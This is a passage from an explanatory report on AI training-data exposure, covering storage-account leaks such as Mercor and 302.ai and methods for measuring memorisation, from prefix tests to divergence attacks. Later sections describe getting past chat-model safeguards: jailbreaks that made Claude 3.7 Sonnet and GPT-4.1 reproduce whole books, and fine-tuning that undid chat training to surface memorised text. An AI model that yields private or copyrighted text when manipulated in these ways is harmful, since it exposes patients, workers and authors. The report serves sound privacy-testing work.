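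The storage account was private, so a tester would have had to find the link in the code repository. Wiz recommends keeping files meant for outsiders in a separate storage account, where the same carelessly created link would have exposed only files that were already public.

### Suppliers of training data

A company that supplies training data may hold material from several AI developers and personal details of the people who create the data. Mercor, for example, recruits experts such as doctors and lawyers to create training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

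In spring 2026, Mercor confirmed a security breach connected with LiteLLM, a widely used library that links applications to AI services. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group had planted code in LiteLLM to collect credentials. Developers removed the code within hours of discovering it, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

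A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims, and it is unclear how the group got the data.

The material exposed in the Mercor breach included biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations,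 and that a class action covers more than 40,000 people. By late April there were at least seven such lawsuits, according to the OECD summary.

The reports are therefore fairly strong evidence that the breach exposed workers' data. The evidence that it exposed training records is weaker. Nolan says the reports that customers' datasets may have leaked are unconfirmed.

An older case gives clearer evidence that an open store contained training data. In March 2024, researchers at UpGuard found two exposed databases belonging to Veritone, a US government contractor. Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets* (2024) reports that the databases held about 1.6 billion documents, including AI training data, staff credentials and data from government clients. Veritone closed them by 30 March, about a week after the discovery. Nobody outside the company knows how long they had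 been open. An anonymous request, like those in the clinic's storage test, would probably have revealed the exposure.

### A borderline case: 302.ai

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai had left 17.6 million files in a public Azure store. The company passes customers' requests to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) gives the fullest account of the contents. Images, video and audio took up nearly all of the store's 22.72 TB. The store also held more than 144,000 chat logs, some with users' dates of birth and home addresses, and more than 26,000 ZIP files of conversation data. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) also mentions business documents.

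Some of the chats came from a customer support assistant that a sex doll manufacturer ran through 302.ai. The manufacturer's customers may never have heard of the company that was storing their messages.

302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. The researchers thought the exposure was probably an accident, but they could not be sure how it had happened. They found no evidence that criminals had copied the files.

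Tech Times UK's account doesn't show that the files were training data. The chat logs recorded the time, the model used and the cost of each exchange, which suggests that 302.ai kept them to run its service. A tester should report this as user data exposure. If 302.ai or one of its customers had used the logs to fine-tune a model, this would also have been training data exposure. The clinic saves its chats for fine-tuning, so the same mistake there would expose training data.

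### Which fault caused which exposure

| Case | Could the wrong people read it? | Did it hold the wrong content? | Did it hold a key to something else? | Did it expose private training records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face datasets | No, they were public by design | Yes | Yes | The scan looked only for credentials |
| Common Crawl | No, it was public by design | Yes | Yes | The scan looked only for credentials |
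| Microsoft | Yes, through the link | Yes, private backups beside public models | Yes, in the backups | No evidence |
| Mercor | Yes, but the route is unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Unconfirmed |
| Veritone | Yes | Unknown | Yes, staff credentials | Yes |
| 302.ai | Yes | No, private files in a store that should have been private | None reported | No evidence |

In the Microsoft case, cancelling the link closed off the storage account but did not fully repair the exposure, because anyone who had already copied a password from the backups could still have used it.

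### Why these cases are not typical

Outside researchers found most of these exposures by searching places that anyone on the internet can reach. They could not have seen a receptionist opening patients' tickets on the clinic's internal network, or a former contractor using an old account. Such access faults may be more common than open databases, but they are much less likely to become public.

The methods are also better at detecting credentials than other private data, because a scanner can check a credential by logging in. A scanner cannot confirm that a paragraph about someone's illness is private and true in this way, so the two Truffle Security scans cannot measure how much medical or personal text the same datasets contain.

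Truffle Security and Wiz both sell products that look for faults like these, so they have a commercial reason to publish striking numbers. Microsoft's report supports Wiz on the main facts. For the 221,303 credentials, readers depend mostly on Truffle Security, which withheld most of the details to prevent their misuse.

An outside researcher rarely knows whether someone else had already accessed the data. Cybernews found no sign of theft at 302.ai, but the best evidence would be in the company's access logs, if it kept any. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reports whether anyone else used the sharing link during its three years online.

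These cases also don't show what share of stores are exposed, because researchers seldom publish how many they checked and found closed. 404 Media reports that thousands of machine-learning tools were open to the internet, some at large technology companies, but doesn't say how many contained training data. The Hugging Face scan comes closest to a full count, but it covers only datasets that their owners chose to publish.

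## How much can a model reproduce when the tester holds the training data?

A developer that holds a model and its training data can prompt the model with the openings of real records, which few outsiders would have, and count how many it completes. The simplest version of this test misses many records the model has memorised, and most later versions are designed to reduce that undercount.

### The prefix test

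Developers often report results from this test when they release a model. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, call it discoverable extraction. For the clinic's assistant it would work like this:

1. The tester draws a sample of tickets from the files that the clinic used for fine-tuning.
2. The tester cuts each ticket into tokens and takes the first 50 as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix.
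3. The model receives the prefix and generates 50 tokens by greedy decoding.
4. The tester compares the output with the suffix, and counts the ticket as extracted only if all 50 tokens match.
5. The extraction rate is the number of tickets extracted divided by the number tested.

If the tester tries 2,000 tickets and the model completes 26 of them, the extraction rate is 1.3%.

The prefix and suffix lengths are conventions: some researchers use 32 tokens for each, and others use prefixes of up to 500 tokens. The suffix length matters most for interpreting the result, because a capable model can often guess a short suffix. In their work on first principles, Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token suffixes about 24% as often from Wikipedia text outside its training data as from its training data. A rate for 10-token suffixes therefore can't be compared with a rate for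 50-token suffixes.

The test suits models that continue a text. A chat model may reply to the prefix instead of continuing it, so the clinic should present each ticket in the layout used for fine-tuning. If the model was fine-tuned only to produce the staff's replies, the patient's message should be the prefix and the staff's reply the suffix.

### Why one greedy answer is not enough

Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, doesn't always produce the most probable passage. Hayes and colleagues show this with one training record and Pythia 12B, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters. The first 36 tokens of the record's suffix each ranked first in the model's predictions, but the 37th ranked second. Greedy decoding picked a different token there, and the rest of the output no longer matched the record. With the correct 37th token, every later token would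 have ranked first too. The greedy test counts this record as not extracted, even though a user who sampled the output would get the exact suffix 16.2% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate the probability itself by multiplying the probabilities of the suffix's tokens. The tester can get all of these by running the whole record through the model once, which takes about as much computing as one greedy test.

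Let p be the probability that a single try produces the suffix. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the suffix at least once in n tries is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001, the chance that the suffix appears at least once in 1,000 tries is about 63%. It is not 100% because the suffix may appear twice in one set of 1,000 tries and not at all in another. The tester can solve the formula for n to find how many tries give a chosen chance. For a 95% chance, n = log(0.05) ÷ log(0.999), or about 3,000 tries.

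| Probability of the suffix in one try | Tries for a 50% chance of seeing it | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 17 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 records, and the results matched its predictions.

The tester still has to decide how high p must be for a record to count as extracted. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) uses a minimum of 0.1%, which later studies have adopted. A 50-token suffix reaches 0.1% only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 87%. That is very high for ordinary text, but only a comparison with text the model never saw can confirm that a threshold is high enough. To assess practical risk, a clinic that limits each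 visitor to 100 messages a day might base its threshold on that limit instead.

### How much the greedy test misses

Hayes and colleagues ran both tests on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was part of Pythia's training data. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the greedy test extracted 1.3% of the emails. Repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04%, nearly seven times as many. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

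These maximum rates assume an unlimited number of queries and depend on how the program picks tokens. Hayes and colleagues used top-k sampling with k set to 40, which picks each token at random from the 40 most probable ones. If any token of a suffix falls outside the top 40, that suffix can never appear.

The greedy test can instead overstate the risk when the query budget is small, because it counts a suffix as a certain success even if sampling would produce it only one time in ten. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, a user would need more than 17 tries per email for the number of emails with at least an even chance of appearing to match the greedy count. The two tests can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same collection, but GPT-Neo produced more emails under repeated sampling.

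The one-pass calculation works for models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in a row of blanks over several steps. The order can vary, and the probability of a suffix varies with it. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted the test by averaging the probability over several runs. They found that exact recovery became more likely when the model filled in fewer tokens at each step. In comparable tests, the diffusion models reproduced substantially less personal information than left-to-right models.

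### Counting near-verbatim matches

An exact-match test rejects a 50-token output that differs from a patient's ticket by one comma. A near-verbatim test would accept it.

Near-verbatim tests usually measure the difference by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. If the ticket contains "pain in my left knee" and the output has "pain in the left knee", the distance is one. A simpler measure, Hamming distance, compares the sequences position by position. It works badly when the output contains an extra token near the start, because that token shifts every later one out of position. Edit distance counts only two changes in that case, one for the extra token and one for the token it pushed off the end.

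Checking for a close match is easy in a greedy test, since there is only one output to compare. Calculating the probability that sampling will produce any acceptable variant is much harder, because the tester has to add up the probabilities of all of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ in no more than two positions. Generating outputs and counting the close ones is also slow, since reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per record.

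Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, offer a cheaper method. It relies on the fact that a memorised passage and its close variants are all likely to be among the model's most probable outputs:

1. The program gives the model the prefix and lists the 40 most probable next tokens.
2. It keeps the 20 most probable continuations so far.
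3. It extends each of these with its own 40 most probable next tokens, and again keeps the best 20.
4. It repeats this until the last token, where it keeps all the continuations, up to 800 of them, along with their exact probabilities.
5. It adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix.

The sum is a minimum because the program may have dropped some close variants. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact suffix and at least a 72% chance of producing it within five edits.

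The same study tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text from its training data. The extraction rate depended heavily on how the researchers counted:

| Method | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The loosest measure gives about four times the rate of the strictest for the same model and text. Rates for Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed close to zero, so the extra matches are probably not just due to chance.

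Models never reproduce some passages exactly, only with small differences. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, allowing five edits added 1,606 passages to the count, and 1,289 of these had no chance of an exact match. Many of the differences were trivial. In one case the model put a space after a dash where the book had none, and it produced this version 78% of the time.

But a small edit distance can hide an important difference. Five wrong tokens might be punctuation or most of a patient's phone number. The tester at the clinic should therefore allow a few edits across the whole ticket but check names, numbers and diagnoses separately for an exact match.

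### Records the model has only partly memorised

Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, try to recover suffixes that greedy decoding gets almost right. They give the model the true text up to each point in the suffix and count the tokens, k, where the true next token is not the model's top choice. Greedy decoding reproduces the whole suffix if k is zero and would need a single correction if k is one.

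The test covered 1,000 records from each of seven sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code, and used the last 10 tokens of each record as the suffix. With Pythia 6.9B, k was zero for 10.5% of the records, one for 8.2% and two for 10.6%. Code was the most exposed, with the model completing more than 40% of the samples exactly.

An attacker does not know where the corrections belong. Membership decoding, the method that Chen and Shokri propose, looks for tokens that the target model considers much more likely than a second model does. The second model, called the reference model, should have memorised less. They used the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters. At each step, the program takes the target model's 20 most probable tokens and gives each one a score:

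score = 2 × (probability in the target model) ÷ (1.5 × (probability in the reference model) + 0.5)

The program then picks the token with the highest score. Suppose a ticket reads "The pain began after ballet". Given the first four words, the clinic's model gives "surgery" a probability of 0.45 and "ballet" 0.35, so greedy decoding picks "surgery". A reference model gives "surgery" 0.40, because it is a common continuation, but "ballet" only 0.001. The scores are 0.82 for "surgery" and 1.40 for "ballet", so membership decoding correctly picks "ballet".

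The added 0.5 prevents a token from scoring highest just because the reference model assigns it a probability near zero. When Chen and Shokri divided one probability by the other without this adjustment, the method recovered almost nothing.

With Pythia 6.9B, membership decoding recovered an average of 9.1% of the suffixes that needed one correction and 0.2% of those that needed two. The greedy test can't recover any of these. Since only 8.2% of the records needed exactly one correction, the gain was less than 1% of all records. Membership decoding also failed on about 13% of the suffixes that greedy decoding gets right, because it sometimes replaced a correct token. It is therefore better to run both tests than to replace the greedy test with membership decoding.

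Chen and Shokri go too far in describing all the records with k above zero, almost 90% of the sample, as partially memorised. A model that predicts six of ten tokens correctly may just be good at predicting ordinary language, which is more likely with such short suffixes. The recovered suffixes are better evidence of memorisation, and the method also worked on longer ones. On Pythia 2.8B it recovered 6.0% of the 50-token suffixes that needed one correction, compared with 6.6% of the 10-token ones.

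The attack needs the beginning of a real record, the probabilities of the top 20 tokens and a suitable reference model. An operator can weaken the attack by returning fewer probabilities or none.

### What makes a model memorise more

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) applied the prefix test with greedy decoding to text that appeared different numbers of times in the training data. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, the 2022 study found that memorisation rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so going from one copy to ten adds about as much to the extraction rate as going from ten to 100. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites other work from 2022 that also found a rise, but a steeper one, with rarely repeated text seldom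 memorised.

According to *Merlin*, near-copies contribute to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies. This matters for the clinic, where staff may have sent the same reply to 50 patients and changed only the name. One study that *Merlin* cites found that removing repeated passages before training cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold.

In existing models, it is hard to separate repetition from other causes of memorisation, because text that appears thousands of times, such as a software licence, is often also simple and formulaic. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing at random which texts to repeat. They trained pairs of models on the same web text and added passages to the data for one model in each pair. The passages included invented biographies, court cases, chats and book extracts, and each appeared between 0 and 256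 times. The models had one billion or eight billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The added passages made up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset, too little to affect the models' general performance.

With the larger model and the smaller collection, 16 copies of a biography were enough for an attacker who knew the rest of it to infer a missing detail almost every time. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse. The model also memorised email addresses and occupations differently from other facts in the same biography. Attackers could still obtain personal details from models that Wei and colleagues trained on reworded versions of each biography. Rewording repeated tickets may therefore stop a model from reproducing their original wording but not from revealing the facts in them.

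The same number of copies had less effect in the larger collection, where they made up a smaller share of the text. The finished model had not memorised passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it had memorised more when the passages appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

The timing and dilution results suggest that fine-tuning is risky, because it comes last and uses a small collection. If the clinic makes three passes over its tickets, the model trains on a reply with 50 near-copies about 150 times. But Wei and colleagues inserted their passages during general training, and they note that memorisation works differently in fine-tuning, so this evidence is indirect. The clinic can measure the effect by saving a copy of the model after each pass and running the same prefix test on every copy. If the second pass barely improves the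 assistant but doubles the extraction rate, one pass is probably enough.

Larger models memorise more. The greedy rate on the Enron emails rose from 0.76% for Pythia 1B to 3.07% for Pythia 12B. *FictionalQA* (2025), in its review of earlier work, reports that larger models also need fewer repetitions. The clinic should therefore repeat the test if its supplier moves the assistant to a larger model, even if the tickets stay the same.

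A longer prefix also raises the extraction rate by giving the model more context, which can make the suffix probable enough to count as extracted. It doesn't change what the model has memorised. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A low rate with short prefixes may therefore understate the risk from someone who holds most of a document and wants the rest.

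### Whole books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues measured how much of each of 200 books they could extract from 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several of the models' developers had used for training. Earlier studies had mostly tested random passages from an entire collection and reported an average.

The researchers took 100-token passages from each book, starting a new one every 10 characters, which produced about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby* alone. For each passage, they calculated the probability that a model would generate the second half when given the first. They then calculated the share of each book's characters that fell inside at least one second half with a probability of 0.1% or more.

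Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but there were striking exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The share of a book that can be extracted also depends on how reliably the suffixes must appear:

| Model | Book | At least 1% probability | At least 10% | At least 50% |
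|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

Model size does not fully explain these differences. Llama 1 65B is almost as large as Llama 3.1 70B but memorised much less of the Harry Potter book. The much smaller Pythia 12B assigned at least 50% probability to a larger share of suffixes from Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did.

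These results come from short passages, each prompted with a real prefix, so an attacker using this method would already need about half the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to recover the whole Harry Potter book from its opening. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it generate 50 tokens at a time, using its own output as the next prompt. They chose the most probable continuations with beam search, as in the near-verbatim method. When generation would have stopped at the end of a chapter, the program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly complete copy of the book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

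The researchers chose 100 of the 200 books at random and picked the other 100 themselves, including many popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. The results are strong evidence that a model can memorise an entire book, but they don't show what share of all books it has memorised.

El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, used the same measure on four books to test a possible fix for memorisation. They added a small trained layer to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, leaving the original parameters unchanged, and report that this substantially reduced how much of the books they could extract. The clinic could run the same kind of test on its tickets before and after any attempt to remove memorised text.

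### Choosing the sample for the clinic's tickets

If the clinic has the weights, it may not need to sample the tickets for the basic test. One pass through 10,000 tickets at 100 tokens each is a million tokens, which is a small job. Sampling becomes necessary when the tester can only send queries, because 3,000 tries for each of 10,000 tickets would take 30 million queries. Sampling can also save time in the near-verbatim search and when staff have to read the matches.

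A simple random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall rate but can easily miss a few badly exposed patients. If the model has memorised 10 of the 10,000 tickets, a random sample of 500 will miss all 10 about 60% of the time. The tester should therefore group the tickets by how often their text repeats, counting near-copies, and test a larger share of the groups most at risk. The results might look like this:

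| Near-copies of the text | Tickets | Tested | Extracted | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8,600 | 400 at random | 2 | 43 |
| Two to nine | 1,100 | 300 at random | 6 | 22 |
| Ten or more | 300 | All 300 | 30 | 30 |

The estimated total is 95 tickets, or just under 1%. The tester must calculate it group by group because the sample deliberately oversamples repeated tickets. Dividing the 38 extracted tickets by the 1,000 tested would give 3.8%, about four times too high.

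The tester can add tickets chosen for other reasons, such as those about mental health or fertility, or those that came last in fine-tuning. The tester should report results for these tickets separately and leave them out of the overall estimate. Patients with many tickets should also be checked individually, because a low average could hide one person whose whole history the model can reproduce, as the average for Books3 hid *1984*.

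Where the tester splits a ticket matters as much as which tickets they choose. Many tickets begin with a greeting and end with a standard signature, so a fixed 50-token split may test only text that nobody needs to protect. The tester should place some splits directly before a private detail. Hayes and colleagues did this with phone numbers in Pythia's training data, using the text before each number as the prefix and the number as the suffix. For long tickets, the tester can move the split along the text, as Cooper and colleagues did with books. Tickets shorter than 100 tokens need a shorter prefix and a separate row in the results.

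The prefix must not contain the details the model is being tested on. If a patient's name appears in both the prefix and the rest of a ticket, the model can copy it from the prompt. Luo and colleagues cite work arguing that cues like this can inflate estimates of memorisation. The tester should look for details that appear in both parts and either move the split or exclude them from the count.

The tester should decide on the sample, the splits and the matching rule before looking at any output, and keep a list of ticket numbers so the clinic can repeat the test on its next model.

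## What can be extracted from a deployed model without its training data?

Testers without access to the training data have extracted thousands of passages from commercial chat models, and in a few cases nearly a whole book. Most of what they recovered is also on the public web or in famous books, partly because they have little else to check the output against.

The prefix test uses real records twice, first as prompts and then to check the output. Someone who can reach the clinic's assistant only through its chat window has no tickets for either purpose. The chat service adds further obstacles:

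- It places each message in a fixed conversational layout, so the model usually replies to a passage instead of continuing it.
- Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as reciting a copyrighted book.
- Filters outside the model can block output that matches protected text.
- The service may charge for queries or limit them, and its operator can change the model partway through a test.

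Researchers have bypassed these safeguards by varying a refused request, giving the model unusual input or fine-tuning it. A tester needs the operator's written permission to use these methods.

### Generating text and ranking it

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with public weights but private training data. They had the model generate a large amount of text from an empty prompt or from short snippets of web pages. They ranked the outputs by how likely each was to be memorised, and searched Google by hand for the most likely ones.

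One of their most effective rankings compares a text's perplexity with how far zlib, a standard compression program, can shrink the text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of 0.99, it is about 1.01.

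Low perplexity alone is a poor guide to memorisation because repetitive text is easy to predict. A line that repeats "please call the clinic" 20 times has low perplexity, but zlib can compress it to a small fraction of its size. An email signature with a name, a job title and a phone number hardly compresses, so if its perplexity is also low, the model has probably memorised it. *Data Reconstruction* (2024) similarly describes the most interesting targets as text that is hard to compress and appears on only a few web pages.

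The 2021 study confirmed about 600 memorised sequences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, put this at roughly 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. They suspected that the method had extracted much more, but that the time needed to check each output by hand limited how much could be confirmed.

### Checking output against nine terabytes of web text

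Nasr and colleagues replaced the Google searches with their own index of a nine-terabyte corpus, which combined four public collections of training text: The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma. Developers take much of their training data from the web, so a corpus this large is likely to contain many of the same pages.

The researchers then built a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A program can look up a passage in it much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. Searching a list of a trillion entries takes about 40 comparisons. The index filled 45 terabytes. Building it and running all the searches took three weeks on one large computer.

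An output counted as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words, appeared in the corpus word for word. To choose that length, the researchers measured overlaps in news articles written after the RedPajama collection. They found none longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded text with little variety, such as lists of numbers.

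They first tested models with public weights, prompting each with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia until it had generated a billion tokens. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA produced 2.9 million different memorised sequences, and the smallest OPT model produced about 39,000. GPT-2 produced 165,628, far more than the 600 found in 2021, although the two studies counted differently. The increase supports the suspicion that the earlier count was limited mainly by the difficulty of checking outputs.

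The training data for GPT-Neo 6B is public, so Nasr and colleagues could also compare their method with the prefix test. After generating several hundred billion tokens, they extracted 1,799 of the 5,010 sequences that the prefix test found, plus 618 that it missed. An outsider can therefore recover a good part of what an insider's test finds, but may need to generate an enormous amount of output.

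An outside tester can't use a web corpus to confirm that a patient's ticket has leaked, because the clinic's tickets aren't on the web. The tester would have to send any suspicious passages to the clinic, whose staff can search 10,000 tickets in seconds.

### Extracting training data from ChatGPT

ChatGPT initially seemed to have memorised almost nothing. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens the researchers generated with gpt-3.5-turbo, the version they tested, belonged to a memorised sequence. The figure was about 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation.

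The researchers then found that some repetitive tasks could make ChatGPT depart from its usual chat behaviour. After a while, the model stopped doing the task and produced unrelated text, which they call divergence. Much of this text was nonsense, but a small part was an exact copy of web pages, poems, computer code or people's contact details.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports 27,171 different memorised examples from $200 worth of queries. The 2023 version reports only that there were more than 10,000. The longest example was a website's terms of service, at over 4,000 characters.

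The web corpus missed many memorised passages. The researchers checked 494 outputs by hand and found 150 on the web, but only 70 in their corpus. They also tried the GPT-2 study's ranking on ChatGPT's output. They describe its precision as high, but web searches found only a little over 30% of even the best-scoring outputs. Some of the others may have come from pages that are no longer online or were never public.

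The researchers used a statistical method, Good–Turing estimation, to estimate how much more they could have extracted. It relies on how often each memorised passage has appeared so far. If most have appeared only once, many more probably remain to be extracted. ChatGPT had produced over 93% of its memorised passages only once, which suggests that about four in five of the next memorised passages it produced would have been new.

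The method gave a minimum of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. The researchers warn that this is probably a very poor estimate, because the same method needed far more data before it became accurate for GPT-Neo 6B. From a comparison with that model, they guess that the total is hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. Their guess assumes that the two models behave alike, which nobody outside OpenAI could check.

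The study also shows that an ordinary prefix test can badly underestimate what a model has memorized. When the researchers ran one on the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced, ChatGPT completed just 3.5% exactly, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%. Chat training had made the passages harder to extract without removing them, so a tester should also test the model from before chat training if the developer can provide it.

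Divergence worked much less well on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but the researchers could trace its output to only 23 training documents, at a cost of $113. The team reported the ChatGPT problem to OpenAI in August 2023, and their particular method no longer works.

Nasr and colleagues had more success with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They fine-tuned chat models on 1,000 examples to make the models continue text again, and left those examples out of the results. The share of outputs containing memorised text rose from 0.29% to 23.73% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.97% to 20.46% for GPT-4. The experiments cost $3 and $30 respectively. Fine-tuning on ordinary documents was about half as effective as fine-tuning on passages the team had already extracted from ChatGPT.

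If the clinic's supplier offers fine-tuning, other customers could use it to extract web text from the underlying model. They shouldn't be able to extract the clinic's tickets this way, as long as the supplier keeps the clinic's fine-tuned version separate.

### Extracting books from commercial models

A tester who suspects that a particular text was in the training data can ask for that text directly. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, did this with 13 books and four commercial models in August and September 2025. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Their method has two phases:

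1. The researchers give the model the first sentence or so of a book and ask it to continue. This phase succeeds if one unbroken run of matching words covers at least 60% of the text they are looking for.
2. They then ask the model again and again to continue, without giving it any more of the book. They stop when the model refuses or signals the end of the book, or when they reach a set number of requests.

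Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak (input designed to bypass a model's safeguards) and allowed up to 10,000 attempts per book.

The output can run to tens of thousands of words, with missing sentences and invented passages in between, so a simple edit distance would be of little use. The researchers instead measure near-verbatim recall, which is the share of the book that appears in long, almost exact passages in the right order. They calculate it as follows:

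1. A program finds the runs of words that the book and the output share exactly.
2. It joins neighbouring runs that are no more than two words apart and discards any result shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, provided the gaps are about the same length in both texts, and discards any result shorter than 100 words.
4. It adds up the matching words, leaving out the gaps, and divides the total by the number of words in the book.

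For example, the program joined six short runs from *Frankenstein* into one passage of 150 words. Nine of those words fell in the gaps between runs, so the passage added 141 words to the total. The 100-word minimum is much stricter than the roughly 38 words in the ChatGPT study. It also means the score leaves out shorter passages and any that appear out of order.

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* varied widely:

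| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Cost of the second phase | Longest passage | Near-verbatim recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words | 4.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and at least 32% of three other books. These were exceptions, and most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The longest passages from three other books show how much the results depended on both the book and the model:

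| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 words | 448 words | 275 words | 474 words |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 words | 571 words | 1,816 words | 205 words |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 words | 138 words | 836 words | None |

A low percentage can still represent a lot of text. Grok 3's score for *A Game of Thrones* was 1.3%, but that was about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the book's characters and events but scored zero because its wording differed from the book's.

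The first phase failed on all four models with a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended. It also failed with Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, published in 2012, so a model can't necessarily reproduce a book that came out before its training data ended.

The tables don't show which model memorised the most, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings for each model and mostly report the best single run. They warn against comparing models on this basis. GPT-4.1's low scores partly reflect its refusals, which always came by the end of the first chapter. The researchers extracted more when they restarted from the first sentence of each chapter and repeated refused requests. The model sometimes accepted a request it had refused a few minutes earlier.

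The interface a tester uses also affects what can be extracted. In an early trial, the researchers extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT website, but they couldn't do so reliably through OpenAI's interface for developers. A tester should therefore use the same interface as the assumed attacker, which for the clinic is the chat window on its website.

Query limits can make such an attack much slower, though someone with many accounts could go faster. If the clinic allowed each visitor 100 messages a day, the run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have taken about a week, and the jailbreak attempts alone on GPT-4.1 would have taken 52 days.

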